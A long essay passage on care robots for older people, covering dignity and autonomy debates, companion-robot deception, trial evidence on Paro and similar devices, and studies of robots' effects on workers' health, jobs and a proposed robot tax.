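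Nussbaum's capability approach, which builds on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, defines a life worthy of dignity by what a person is able to do and be. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, moving freely, forming attachments, play, and having the social basis of self-respect, and argues that everyone should reach a threshold level in all ten. A capability is a real option that the person may decline. For example, a person who is fasting has the option to eat, while a person who is starving does not.

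Sharkey recalls the case of Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina who had had a stroke and lost her appeal against a decision to deny her a night-time carer. McDonald said that living with dignity, to her, meant going to bed knowing she would have help to reach the toilet. The ruling did not change her worth as a human being, but she lost the option of getting to the toilet at night, which most adults have.

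The Sharkeys report a similar case from a British parliamentary inquiry. A man in hospital had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When his wife complained, the nurse told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. Clean sheets would have protected his skin, but he wanted to be able to avoid wetting the bed. The Sharkeys suggest a robot wheelchair that a patient could summon and direct to the toilet. On the capability account, such a machine would add to the patient's dignity even if it were not designed to be polite.

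However, whether the robot is an improvement depends on what it replaces. The wheelchair is clearly better than waiting ninety minutes, but it may be worse than a carer who comes when called. Once such a machine exists, an authority that wants to save money has a new reason to withdraw the carer.

Sharkey applies Nussbaum's list to care robots and finds that most of them expand some capabilities and threaten others. A powered suit that helps someone walk lets her move more freely, which gives her more chances to meet people. A robot that stops a person with dementia from leaving the building restricts her movement but may let her live at home for longer. Such cases are hard to decide because Nussbaum holds that one capability cannot make up for the lack of another. Sharkey finds some help in the work of Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who interviewed disadvantaged people in Israel and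 Britain. They observed that some capabilities tend to lead to others, while some disadvantages harm the rest of a person's life. Nussbaum has since accepted that capabilities that lead to others may take priority when a tragic choice is unavoidable.

Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities has gaps when applied to robots. It omits privacy, which Sharkey derives from the capability for self-respect. It also includes attachments "to things and people", so a robot seal could satisfy part of the list if the phrase is read literally. Nussbaum developed her approach for questions of global justice and did not consider that a machine might replace a nurse or a friend. Sharkey thinks the list may need to include care by real human beings, at least some of the time.

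### Six concerns about robots in elder care

Two years before her paper on dignity, Sharkey wrote *Granny and the robots* with Noel Sharkey. The paper raised six concerns, based on human rights and the welfare of older people, that have shaped much of the later debate. The table sorts the concerns by the values on policy lists and gives an example of each.

| Concern | Value mainly at stake | How it could arise |
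|---|---|---|
| Less human contact | Companionship, and health | A son calls through the robot and stops visiting |
| Feeling like an object, loss of control | Dignity and autonomy | A machine lifts a resident without asking her |
| Loss of privacy | Privacy | An operator steers the camera into her room while she dresses |
| Loss of personal liberty | Autonomy | A robot blocks the door or takes away fattening food |
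| Deception and infantilisation | Honesty and dignity | A resident takes the robot for a friend, and staff treat her like a child with a toy |
| Older people in charge of robots | Autonomy, safety and responsibility | A man in a powered suit kicks a nurse |

Few of the lists name honesty as a value, although the British rules cover deception. The concerns about liberty and about control also conflict. The Sharkeys ask whether a robot should obey an old woman who orders it to throw her off the balcony. Almost everyone would say no, but the Sharkeys warn that each sensible exception to obedience makes the next one easier. A robot that turns off a forgotten cooker might later restrain someone from climbing on a chair, and they call the eventual result "authoritarian robotics".

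Their example of a better balance is a flat, with no robot, that Roger Orpwood and colleagues fitted out for a man with dementia. If he left the cooker or the taps on, the system turned them off, but he could override it. If he went near the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted the care staff. He slept better and was less often incontinent. The system left him free to go out and was certainly gentler than a locked door. But it may have worked partly because he thought his daughter was there, in which case it protected his liberty partly by deceiving him.

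The Sharkeys also propose that a robot should ask permission before it lifts or moves anyone, and that a monitoring robot should ask before it starts and show when it is monitoring. An inspector could check both rules. They also want guidelines on how long a person may be alone with a robot, but they give no figure, and neither does Nevejans, writing four years later.

### Dignity as the rule above the other rules

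Some legal scholars want dignity to be the overarching legal instrument for governing care robots. They argue that safety standards cover injury but not privacy, and that data protection law does not cover loneliness or dependence on a machine. Critics also find both too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. Codes of ethics can cover all these matters, but nobody can enforce them, and a company can sign one for show. In these scholars' view, dignity is already a binding principle of law and is flexible enough to cover machines that nobody has built yet. It would also oblige states to protect residents from private firms as well as from officials.

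Macklin and Pinker's complaint about vagueness is a serious problem for this proposal, and lawyers have made it too. Christopher McCrudden studied how judges use dignity in human rights cases and concluded that it does not give them a universal, principled basis for their decisions. A robot arm that feeds people who cannot lift a spoon may help one man recover some dignity by letting him eat without a nurse feeding him, but it may deprive another of the only half-hour of the day when anybody sat with him. Supporters of the proposal count feeding robots among the machines that promote dignity and the loss of human contact among the threats to it, so a judge who had only the word to go on could decide either way.

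Supporters reply that McCrudden himself accepts a minimum core: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect that worth and avoid treatment incompatible with it, and the state exists for individuals rather than the reverse. They also point to the history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its drafters could not agree on a philosophical basis for human rights, so they first agreed on practices to prohibit, such as torture and slavery, and then gave dignity as the justification. Because the word was vague, each delegation could understand it in its own way, which helped them reach agreement.

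But that history supports a more modest role for dignity. The drafters decided what to forbid before they used the word to explain why, and nobody has yet agreed on a similar list for care robots. The minimum core would presumably rule out strapping a resident into a feeding machine against her will, though forbidding that hardly requires a new legal instrument. It doesn't settle how many meals a week she may eat with only a robot for company. Dignity could still be useful when a machine is physically safe and stores no data but humiliates the people who use it, because a court could at least hear the complaint. But a manufacturer needs to know before building the machine whether the design is acceptable.

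### Independence, influence and other people

Even if Macklin is right that dignity comes down to respect for autonomy, starting with autonomy would not make things much simpler. Like "dignity", the word has several meanings, even leaving aside engineers' use of it for machines.

When makers of care robots say "autonomy", they often mean independence, the ability to manage without other people's help. The American philosopher George Agich distinguishes the two: an independent person makes decisions and carries them out alone, whereas an autonomous person may carry them out with help. Laitinen and colleagues describe a resident who could not move around by herself and kept her closets in order by telling a visiting friend where everything should go. She depended completely on her friend to do the work, but she made the decisions. A robot could do the same work, though it would offer less company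 than the friend did.

Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, divides autonomy more finely, using six pairs of terms from the bioethicist Bart Collopy. One pair separates making a decision from carrying it out. My Spoon, a Japanese feeding robot, helps people who cannot use cutlery carry out their decisions by letting them pick a piece of food with a joystick. Another pair separates freedom now from freedom in the long run. Buddy, a small social robot, lets a lonely resident call her family at once, but if the calls replace visits, she may eventually lose the company she wanted. A third pair contrasts support for a person's choices with freedom from interference. Stevie, a robot that can monitor residents' health, may help them make better-informed decisions but may also intrude on those who never wanted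 monitoring.

Autonomy can also mean freedom from covert influence. A choice is less a person's own if someone has steered it in ways she doesn't notice or understand. Li makes a related point about Paro, a furry robot seal for people with dementia. Its looks and responses may lead users to think it has feelings, so they are no longer well informed about what they are dealing with, even if the designers didn't mean to mislead them.

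Li's main proposal is to define autonomy relationally, as the ability to make one's own decisions and act on them within one's social relationships. Li objects that the usual, individualistic idea treats people as either competent to decide alone or not competent at all, although many old people can make some decisions and prefer to talk them over. A robot that helps someone practise walking gives her more independence, but it may also replace the therapist or nurse she would have talked to, and people often work out what they want in such conversations.

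Li supports this with interviews from a nursing home in Suzhou, China, in 2019. When asked what matters for good care, five residents and eight staff members spoke of human bonds, attentiveness, respect and promptness. These interviews can show that residents of one home value relationships, but they are weak evidence for a theory of autonomy, because someone can value relationships highly and still think of autonomy as deciding for oneself. One resident would have benefited from more independence, as she complained that it took at least ten minutes for anyone to come after she rang the bell in an emergency.

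The relational account also creates a risk that a family helping a person decide will end up deciding for her. Li describes doctors in Japan who are reluctant to give a patient a diagnosis without the family's involvement. Li's definition still leaves control with the person, which suggests a practical test of whether she can refuse after everyone has had their say.

Small changes to the care-home robot show how these kinds of autonomy come apart:

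- The robot learns to guide a resident to the dining room, so she no longer waits for a care assistant. She is more independent. But the walk was when she used to discuss her treatment with the assistant, and now she decides alone.
- The maker gives the robot a disappointed voice for residents who refuse a tablet. More of them take their medicine without a nurse, which looks like independence in the home's records. They do it partly to please a machine that cannot be disappointed.
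- The robot calls a resident's daughter whenever she hesitates over a tablet. If she asked for this, it supports her relational autonomy. If the daughter arranged it, it may be little more than pressure.

A seller could truthfully advertise each change as promoting autonomy, so a buyer should ask which kind of autonomy it promotes and which kind it reduces.

### A robot that seems to care

The disappointed voice works because people respond to signs of feeling even in a machine that has none. Much of the comfort that companion robots give works the same way, and the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this makes them wrong. In 2002 he argued that the owner of a robot pet can benefit significantly only by mistaking it, consciously or not, for a real animal. He called the owner's attitude sentimentality "of a morally deplorable sort". In his view, people have a duty to themselves,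 though a weak one, to see the world as it is, so makers who encourage the mistake act unethically.

The Sharkeys dispute the first step, arguing that some of the benefit does not depend on false belief. An 84-year-old man with the after-effects of a stroke talked much more to his children once he had a robot dog, because it gave them all something to talk about. Other people may play along knowingly, as a theatre audience does. The psychologist Sherry Turkle and colleagues showed children the machinery inside two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the children still regarded them as possible friends. The Sharkeys infer that older people, too, might still benefit from a robot after someone has explained how it works. But if an explanation leaves the feeling of friendship intact, a label that identifies the robot as a machine, as the British rules require, may do little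 to protect a lonely person.

The reply that users are playing along is weakest for people with dementia, for whom some of these robots were designed. Laitinen and colleagues cite a study in which nursing-home staff valued Paro and did not mind whether a resident took it for a robot, a seal or a baby. Staff training encourages them to accept how residents see things. That is probably good advice for avoiding distress, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has wronged the resident. Sparrow's argument doesn't settle this either, because it rests on a duty to oneself that a person with severe dementia may be unable to fulfil. In her case, it is better to ask how other people respond to her mistake.

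If the robot calms a frightened woman for an afternoon and nobody exploits her belief, it is hard to say that anyone has wronged her. That changes when someone uses her belief for their own purposes. In a 2017 experiment by Masahiro Shiomi and colleagues, people hugged by a large teddy-bear robot were more willing to tell it personal things than people who got no hug. Suppose the care-home robot wins a resident's confidence this way and passes on what she says to the nurses. She has lost some of her privacy while thinking she was confiding in a friend. The Sharkeys describe another misuse, in which relatives stay away with an easier conscience because Granny has "the robot to talk to". Whether the robot eases her loneliness can be measured, but either way the relatives have used its apparent affection to excuse their neglect.

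Even a kind deception can fail to give a person everything they wanted. Alice, a robot that looks like a girl, asks older people for small favours, such as opening a window, so that they can feel useful. Laitinen and colleagues like the idea but wonder in what sense the favour helps anyone. They would rather have people and robots do such tasks together, so that somebody benefits from the open window.

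Infantilisation seems to depend more on the staff than on the machine. Critics of doll therapy say that it treats dementia as a second childhood, and the same criticism could apply to a robot baby. Yet Turkle and colleagues found that older people felt free to play with robots when researchers presented such play as a valued, grown-up activity.

This suggests some fairly modest limits for the care-home robot. It can ask after a resident's grandchildren, but it shouldn't claim to have missed her. It should tell her, in words she can follow and more than once if she forgets, that the nurse will hear about it when she refuses a pill. The home should not count the robot's conversations with her as visits.

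## Health and companionship: what robots have been measured to do

A resident's loneliness, and how often she shouts or smiles, are easier to measure than whether a robot respects her dignity. Researchers have run dozens of trials that compare such outcomes before and after a robot pet or humanoid arrives. Economists have also studied how industrial robots affect the health of people in the places that use them. Much of this evidence is newer than the main value catalogues.

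### The pooled trials

In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) reviewed 34 trials that randomly assigned people to a robot or a comparison group. The trials had 2,476 participants in 17 countries, and Kim and Jeon could combine the results of 20 trials. The comparison groups received ordinary care, another activity such as reading, a switched-off robot, or a place on a waiting list. Fourteen trials involved older people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Others involved autistic children or children facing a painful procedure, so the averages cover more than care homes.

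Because the trials used different questionnaires, Kim and Jeon converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. A positive figure favours the robot.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
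|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 504 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |
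| Social skills (autistic children) | 5 | 151 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 |

The confidence interval gives the range of average effects that are consistent with the trials' results. The prediction interval matters more to a care home manager because it gives the range in which the true effect in one new setting would probably fall. All seven prediction intervals include both no effect and some harm.

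Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include agitation, anxiety, delusions and apathy, show an average benefit that chance is unlikely to explain. That result loses statistical significance if any one of five of the six trials is left out. Four of the six trials also appear in the agitation row, and three of those four contributed only agitation or anxiety scores to the top row. The one positive finding is therefore partly the agitation result under a broader name. Kim and Jeon also attribute a figure from an Australian trial to a Hong Kong trial in one paragraph, though this error may not have affected the calculation.

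The other rows don't show that robots fail. For depression, the confidence interval runs from a negligible harm to an almost moderate benefit, so the trials are too few and too small to establish whether robots help. Participants and their carers also know whether the participant is stroking a robot, a weakness that larger trials wouldn't fix. Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 trials at low risk of bias. They rated the certainty of the evidence low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for everything else.

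Earlier reviewers were often more favourable. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025), a review of reviews, includes a meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues. Its 1,256 participants became significantly less agitated with robots but no less depressed. A 2023 meta-analysis of Paro, the robot seal, covered 12 trials and 1,461 people. According to *Development of Mind–Body Interventions for the Emergency Department*, it found small benefits for anxiety, agitation and depression and a moderate reduction in medication.

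Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Kim and Jeon noticed that four publications drew on the same 415 Australians, and they counted each group of participants only once per outcome. They also replaced the statistical method in their original submission with one that produces fewer false positives when trials are few and differ a lot. So the evidence looks weaker partly because they handled it more strictly, not because newer robots did worse.

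### Loneliness, and the people behind the robot

The results look better for loneliness, which is not among Kim and Jeon's seven outcomes. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, combined 19 studies with 1,083 older adults and found a moderate average reduction of 0.59 on a similar scale. Only eight of the studies had a control group. The others compared the same people before and after, and people who join a study when they are loneliest may feel better a few weeks later anyway. However, the studies with control groups showed a larger reduction, so missing controls don't obviously explain the result.

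Loneliness fell more in institutions than among people living at home, and more in Japan and Turkey than in the United States. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between robot pets, humanoids and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, though with 19 studies they could easily have missed a difference. Still, a care home can't cite this review to show that a robot's body or face helps with loneliness.

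*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness Among Community-Dwelling* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial in Tokyo with 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone and felt lonely. About half got a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks, while the control group got nothing until the trial was over. The 68 people who finished were 82 years old on average, and 64 of them were women. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, the robot group improved by 3.7 points and the control group by 0.6, a difference of 3.1 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Well-being also improved slightly, but depression did not change significantly.

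Trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, listened to each voice message and composed a sympathetic reply, which the robot spoke. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. Participants exchanged messages an average of 5.5 times a day. It seems fair to call this a trial of human company delivered through a robot. A home that bought the same machine with software in place of the operators would be buying something Murayama and Takase did not test.

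The benefit was also modest by the researchers' own standard. They had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful and an earlier trial of Paro had reached. The follow-up survey came at the end of the four weeks, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

### A seal, a switched-off seal and usual care

The Tokyo trial could not separate the robot's effect from that of the attention that came with it. An older and larger trial came closer. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, tested Paro with 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in and around Brisbane. They randomly assigned whole facilities to each group, because residents of the same facility might otherwise have come across each other's seals. Nine facilities (138 residents) got Paro, ten (140) got a plush toy, and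 nine (137) continued with usual care.

The plush toy was a Paro with its robotic functions disabled. In both groups, a research assistant brought the object in the afternoon, when agitation tends to be highest, gave a fixed introduction, and left the resident alone with it for 15 minutes. Residents had three sessions a week for ten weeks. In previous studies, somebody had led the sessions, and that person might have produced some of the effect.

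The assistants filmed each resident for half an hour before the programme began and again in weeks 1, 5, 10 and 15. Trained coders then recorded how long she looked at the object, talked, showed pleasure or anger, or was agitated. Staff separately filled in a standard questionnaire on agitation. Each coder worked on only one group, so they did not know about the others. If some coders were stricter than others, this could have created a false difference between groups, but agreement between coders was very high.

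Compared with usual care, a resident given Paro gets a visit, something soft to hold, and a machine that moves and makes noises when she touches it. A resident given the toy also gets a visit and something soft to hold, but the toy doesn't move or make noises. A manager can therefore judge whether the electronics are worth paying for only by comparing Paro with the toy.

After ten weeks, residents looked at Paro more than at the toy (a moderate effect of 0.61) and talked somewhat more (0.29). Paro's effects on mood and agitation did not differ significantly from the toy's. Compared with usual care, Paro produced small improvements in pleasure (0.20) and agitation (0.12) on film, but the staff questionnaire showed no difference in agitation between any of the groups. Many staff left the questionnaire blank or half finished, so it may have missed a difference.

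Some of the early effect was novelty. In week 1 Paro gave residents more pleasure than the toy did, but by week 5 the difference was no longer significant. In week 15, five weeks after the sessions stopped, Moyle and colleagues found no lasting benefit. They also saw more anger in the Paro group than in the usual-care group in weeks 1 and 5. In the films, a few residents seemed angry about being interrupted, about other people handling the seal, or about having to give it back.

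Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be an adequate substitute for Paro where money is short. This goes a little beyond what their trial showed. Their toy had Paro's fur and its weight, which is about that of a newborn baby, and an ordinary toy might not work as well. Also, failing to find a difference between the toy and Paro does not prove that there is none.

Later work has complicated the result but not overturned it. All four trials that Kim and Jeon list for agitation used Paro, and their combined results suggest a benefit but do not establish one. The largest single effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms (1.05) came from a four-month trial in care homes with a different robot pet, Joy for All.

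It is also unclear which residents benefit. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week Paro programme in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more. In a Norwegian trial, Paro helped quality of life only in residents with severe dementia. Residents in that trial used Paro in groups, which may partly explain the difference.

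### Replacing people or bringing them together

Critics of companion robots fear that they will replace human contact, while supporters say that they prompt it. Abbo and colleagues put both possibilities under a single value, connectedness, and call them "social substitute" and "social enabler". The same robot could do both, because the two effects concern different people's behaviour. It might lead the residents and visitors who are present to talk more, and also lead relatives to stop coming or a manager to cut the staff.

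There is some evidence that robots prompt people to interact with each other. In a 2013 trial by Robinson and colleagues, Paro gave nursing home residents something to talk about. A meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues found a moderate improvement in social interaction (0.49), although the confidence interval started at 0.01. The underlying scales record facial, physical and verbal engagement, some of which may have been with the robot rather than with other people. Moyle and colleagues found that residents rarely used the object to engage with other people, and that Paro had no significant advantage over the toy. But they had left each resident alone with the seal, with few chances to show it to anyone.

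Murayama and Takase asked participants before and after the four weeks how often they met or telephoned friends, neighbours and relatives. The robot group's answers did not change significantly compared with the control group's, though some participants wrote that the robot had encouraged them to talk to others. With 34 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest change, and messages that relatives sent through the robot may not have counted as calls.

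The fear that robots will replace human care is harder to test in a trial. If relatives visit less because a resident has a robot for company, the change will probably take months or years. Managers decide about staffing after buying a robot, whereas the Australian researchers added sessions to the care that residents already received. None of Kim and Jeon's seven outcomes is a measure of visits or staff hours, so the lack of evidence for replacement is not very reassuring. Comparing visitor books and staff rosters from homes that bought robots several years ago with those from similar homes that didn't would be more useful than another ten-week trial.

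Kim and Jeon recommend that robots add to human care, with a person guiding their use, and Moyle and colleagues say that Paro should not replace staff time. This sensible advice conflicts with a common reason for buying robots. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* (2023), a review of assistive devices, examines the "double-benefit" argument that such devices make care more efficient and make people feel better, and counts seven studies in which Paro significantly improved well-being. If Paro starts conversations mainly when a nurse sits down with the group, the care home needs the nurse's time to get the social benefit and can't count that time as saved.

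### Injuries, deaths and mental health at work

The values of health and safety also cover people who work, or used to work, with robots. Most of the evidence about them concerns industrial robots. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) uses injury records that about 80,000 American employers a year, mostly in hazardous industries, sent to the safety regulator between 2005 and 2011.

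They had no count of the robots in each town, so they estimated each area's exposure from its industries:

*exposure of an area in a given year = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the area's jobs in 1990) × (the industry's robots nationwide that year per thousand workers it had in 1990)*

Suppose a tenth of a town's workers made cars in 1990, and the car industry now has 30 robots per thousand of its 1990 workers. The car industry then adds 3 robots per thousand workers to the town's exposure, whether or not the town's own factory has bought any robots.

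Comparing exposed and unexposed areas could mislead. An industry might buy robots because its injury rate is high, or because it is already struggling for reasons that also harm its workers. Gihleb and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that predicts American robot use but should have no other connection with American workers' health. Their variable combined robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries with each area's mix of industries in 1970. Their estimates use only the part of American exposure that this variable predicts.

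The method fails if something else affected the same industries on both continents. Competition from Chinese imports is the obvious candidate, but the results held when the researchers accounted for it. They also found no sign that injuries had already fallen between 1996 and 2001 in the areas that gained more robots after 2005.

An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.34 robots per thousand workers, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, which is 16% of the average. In manufacturing the reduction was about 28%. Because these are rates per worker, a smaller workforce alone would not lower them, but the loss of the most dangerous jobs could. That would be good for the workers who remain but may not be good for those who held the dangerous jobs. Injuries serious enough to keep people off work did not change significantly.

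The same increase in exposure raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5% and days of poor mental health by 14.9%. Suicides did not change significantly. These figures cover everyone in an area, including people who had lost their jobs or feared that they would. The growth in robots over the period was much smaller than one standard deviation and would imply about 3% more deaths from drug or alcohol abuse.

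Another American study, *Death by Robots?* (2022), also linked automation between 1993 and 2007 to higher mortality at ages 45 to 54, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The increase included deaths from overdose, heart disease and suicide, though Gihleb's results did not show an increase in suicide.

Germany has more robots per worker than the United States, yet Gihleb and colleagues found no significant harm to mental health there. They followed 6,228 people and based each person's exposure to robots on their 1994 industry, so that later job changes could not distort it. Greater exposure was associated with 5% less disability and 4% less physically demanding work. They attribute the mental health result to German workers mostly keeping their jobs or retraining. This explanation fits the facts, but Germany and the United States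 differ in many ways, and another study of German workers did find worse mental health. The evidence on injuries is more consistent. Luo and colleagues report on VoxDev that robots also made workplaces safer in Chinese cities.

Fatal accidents may be an exception. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 33 American states from 1996 to 2010 and found that 10% more robots meant 0.9% fewer non-fatal injuries but up to 1.3% more fatal ones. By its estimate, robots prevented about 33,000 injuries a year and added 42 deaths. The deaths offset between 14% and 27% of the monetary benefit. Hospital stays fell among younger workers but rose among middle-aged workers, particularly for conditions linked to despair, such as alcohol and drug abuse.

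Ang and colleagues mention a search of official records that found 41 robot-related deaths in the whole country between 1992 and 2017. Even if that search missed many, robots striking or crushing people can hardly account for the estimated 42 additional deaths every year. Fatal injuries involving machinery also did not rise significantly, while those involving tools, ladders and other equipment did. Robots may have taken over routine tasks and left people with riskier ones, such as repairs, or the method may have picked up some other change in the same states.

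These findings provide little evidence about care home staff. In Gihleb's data, service employers, nearly all of them in health care, reported about 10 injuries per 100 workers a year, compared with 6 in manufacturing. The service employers had hardly any industrial robots, and exposure to robots made no significant difference to their injury rate. A robot that lifts residents might prevent back injuries among care assistants, but the factory studies can't show that it does.

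### More exact entries for a list

The value catalogues seldom specify whose health or companionship they mean, compared with what, or for how long. Drafters of an entry on companionship could now ask whoever sells or buys a robot to compare it with a cheaper object and with the same amount of human attention, since almost anything may do better than nothing. They could also ask for results over the period for which the care home intends to use the robot, because in the Australian trial the gain in pleasure during sessions with Paro fell by more than half between week 1 and week 10. And they could require the home to record visits and staff time before and after the purchase, so that the European Parliament's worry about human contact could be checked.

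The trials don't show where to set the limit Nevejans wanted on how long a person may be alone with a machine. Residents in the Australian trial spent at most 45 minutes a week with Paro, but the care-home robot will chat for as long as a resident likes. Anyone who writes a specific limit into a rule will have to justify it on other grounds or fund a longer study.

"Health" also needs dividing. For residents, an entry could name the symptom a robot is meant to relieve, because a robot's effect on agitation is weak evidence of its effect on depression. For workers, it could list injuries, deaths and mental health separately, with figures by age, since one may improve while another worsens. It should also include people who no longer work there, because a rule that protects only those working beside the robot would leave out a 50-year-old who lost a job to it, and the American studies suggest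 that people of that age are among those most at risk.

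## Wealth, work and fair access

When a robot replaces a worker, her lost wages may go to customers as lower prices or to the robot's owner as profit. In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament expected robots to bring efficiency and savings in production, transport, medical care and farming. It thought lower-skilled jobs in labour-intensive sectors were the most vulnerable, and worried that wealth might become concentrated in a few hands. In the Charter, it defined justice partly as "affordability of homecare and healthcare robots in particular".

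A single purchase can bring wealth, work and fair access into conflict. Suppose a care home buys sensors that monitor the beds at night and dismisses one of its two night assistants. Output per worker rises, but the dismissed assistant loses her wages, and residents pay less only if the manager uses the savings to lower fees.

### Sixty robots in one town

Robots affect employment in two opposite ways. A welding robot displaces welders, but it may also make cars cheaper. People may then buy more cars or spend the savings on other things, leading firms to hire for work that robots cannot do. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) estimated the net effect in the United States between 1990 and 2007.

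They compared 722 commuting zones, areas in which most residents also work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and from robot adoption in the same industries in Europe. Using European figures filters out purely American causes of job losses, such as a slump at the car makers. Gihleb and colleagues later applied the same method to injuries.

The most exposed zones had followed much the same trends as the others between 1970 and 1990. The results also held when the researchers accounted for Chinese and Mexican imports and for investment in computers, and when they left out Detroit.

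"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a US commuting zone's employment rate, the share of its population with jobs, by 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones. The national loss was smaller, about 0.2 points, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods and profits on robots.

In a town of 100,000 working-age people, about 60,000 have jobs, so one robot per thousand workers means 60 robots, not 100. The table shows what both estimates imply for such a town.

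| | Compared with a town that got no new robots | At the national average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the employment rate | −0.39 points | −0.2 points |
| Jobs lost | 390 | 200 |
| Jobs lost per robot | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Change in wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |

At the national rate, a worker on $40,000 a year would lose about $170. That rate is the less certain of the two because it comes from a model rather than a comparison of real places. The model rests on several assumptions, including that robots cut costs by about 30% and that each does the work of three people. In the model, income from capital also rises by 1.87%, so shareholders gain while people who live on wages lose.

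Many of the jobs lost to robots are in businesses that don't use them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about two-thirds of the fall in demand for labour in a zone exposed to robots comes from shops, builders, personal services such as hairdressing, and other businesses that lose customers when local wages fall.

### Places where the jobs did not disappear

Other researchers have found no overall loss of jobs. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but local employment held up because services hired more people. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a review that covers this work, cautions that total employment can hold steady even when young people can no longer enter their parents' trade and have to take service jobs with different pay.

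Studies of single firms tend to show even better results for employment, but they can mislead. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) points out that French and Spanish firms that bought robots grew at their competitors' expense, so hiring at these firms may have come with layoffs at their competitors. The American result may also have changed over time. Chung and Lee applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework to more recent years and found that the local effect on employment eventually turned positive.

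Nearly all of this evidence concerns factories. The most relevant study for care robots, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), examined 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017. About a quarter of them used a robot, most often a monitor that alerts staff when a resident has fallen or left bed. Only 2.8% had a robot for communicating with residents.

A nursing home that cannot find staff may buy robots for that reason, which would make robots look worse for employment than they are. To avoid this bias, Eggleston and colleagues used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home, because subsidies made robots easier to buy whatever a home's circumstances. They estimated that homes with robots had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, and that their managers were less likely to call staff retention a problem. The increase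 was entirely in non-regular jobs, which are often part-time or temporary and carry fewer benefits. The estimates for regular staff were negative but not statistically significant.

The estimated 26% rise in total employment is hard to believe if it means more paid work. The average home had 80 staff, so the rise comes to about 20 extra people, which is a lot to attribute to a bed monitor or a lifting aid. Revenue did not grow significantly, and the survey did not record hours. If the figure is right, homes probably divided much the same work among more part-timers. In an earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found lower monthly wages for regular nurses and took this as consistent with a lighter burden of care, though nurses might see it simply as a pay cut.

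Work published in 2025 is more encouraging about how staff spend their time. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston used repeated observations of Japanese homes and found that care workers shifted towards "human touch" tasks as robots took over others. Homes with robots also restrained residents less and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers. However, they report in a research brief for the Cato Institute that robots helping residents move about were associated with more falls.

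Poorer workers seem to have the most at stake, whatever happens to the total number of jobs. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations by their exposure to robots. The lowest-paid group is 0.23 standard deviations above the average, and the highest-paid group is 0.65 below it. The gap by required education is wider, from 0.85 above for jobs requiring the least education to 1.22 below for those requiring the most. Exposure does not always mean job loss, since an assistant may keep her job after a machine takes over the lifting. But the pattern fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that robots significantly reduced wages only in roughly the bottom third of the wage distribution.

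### The robot tax

A robot tax would charge employers for using machines in place of people. Its best-known advocate, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, proposed it about a decade ago and again in 2026. Gates argues that an employer who hires someone pays payroll tax on her earnings, but one who buys a robot can usually write off the cost at once, according to Pringle's *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026). *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (The News International, 2026) reports that he would define a unit of labour and charge an equivalent payroll tax on it, whether a person or a machine did the work.

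Suppose the payroll tax is 10%. A worker who earns $40,000 a year costs her employer $44,000. A robot that does the same work for $42,000 a year is cheaper for the employer, even though it costs more than her wage. A $4,000 charge on the robot would make it cheaper to keep her. If the robot cost only $30,000, the employer would still replace her, but the charge would give the government $4,000 towards her retraining.

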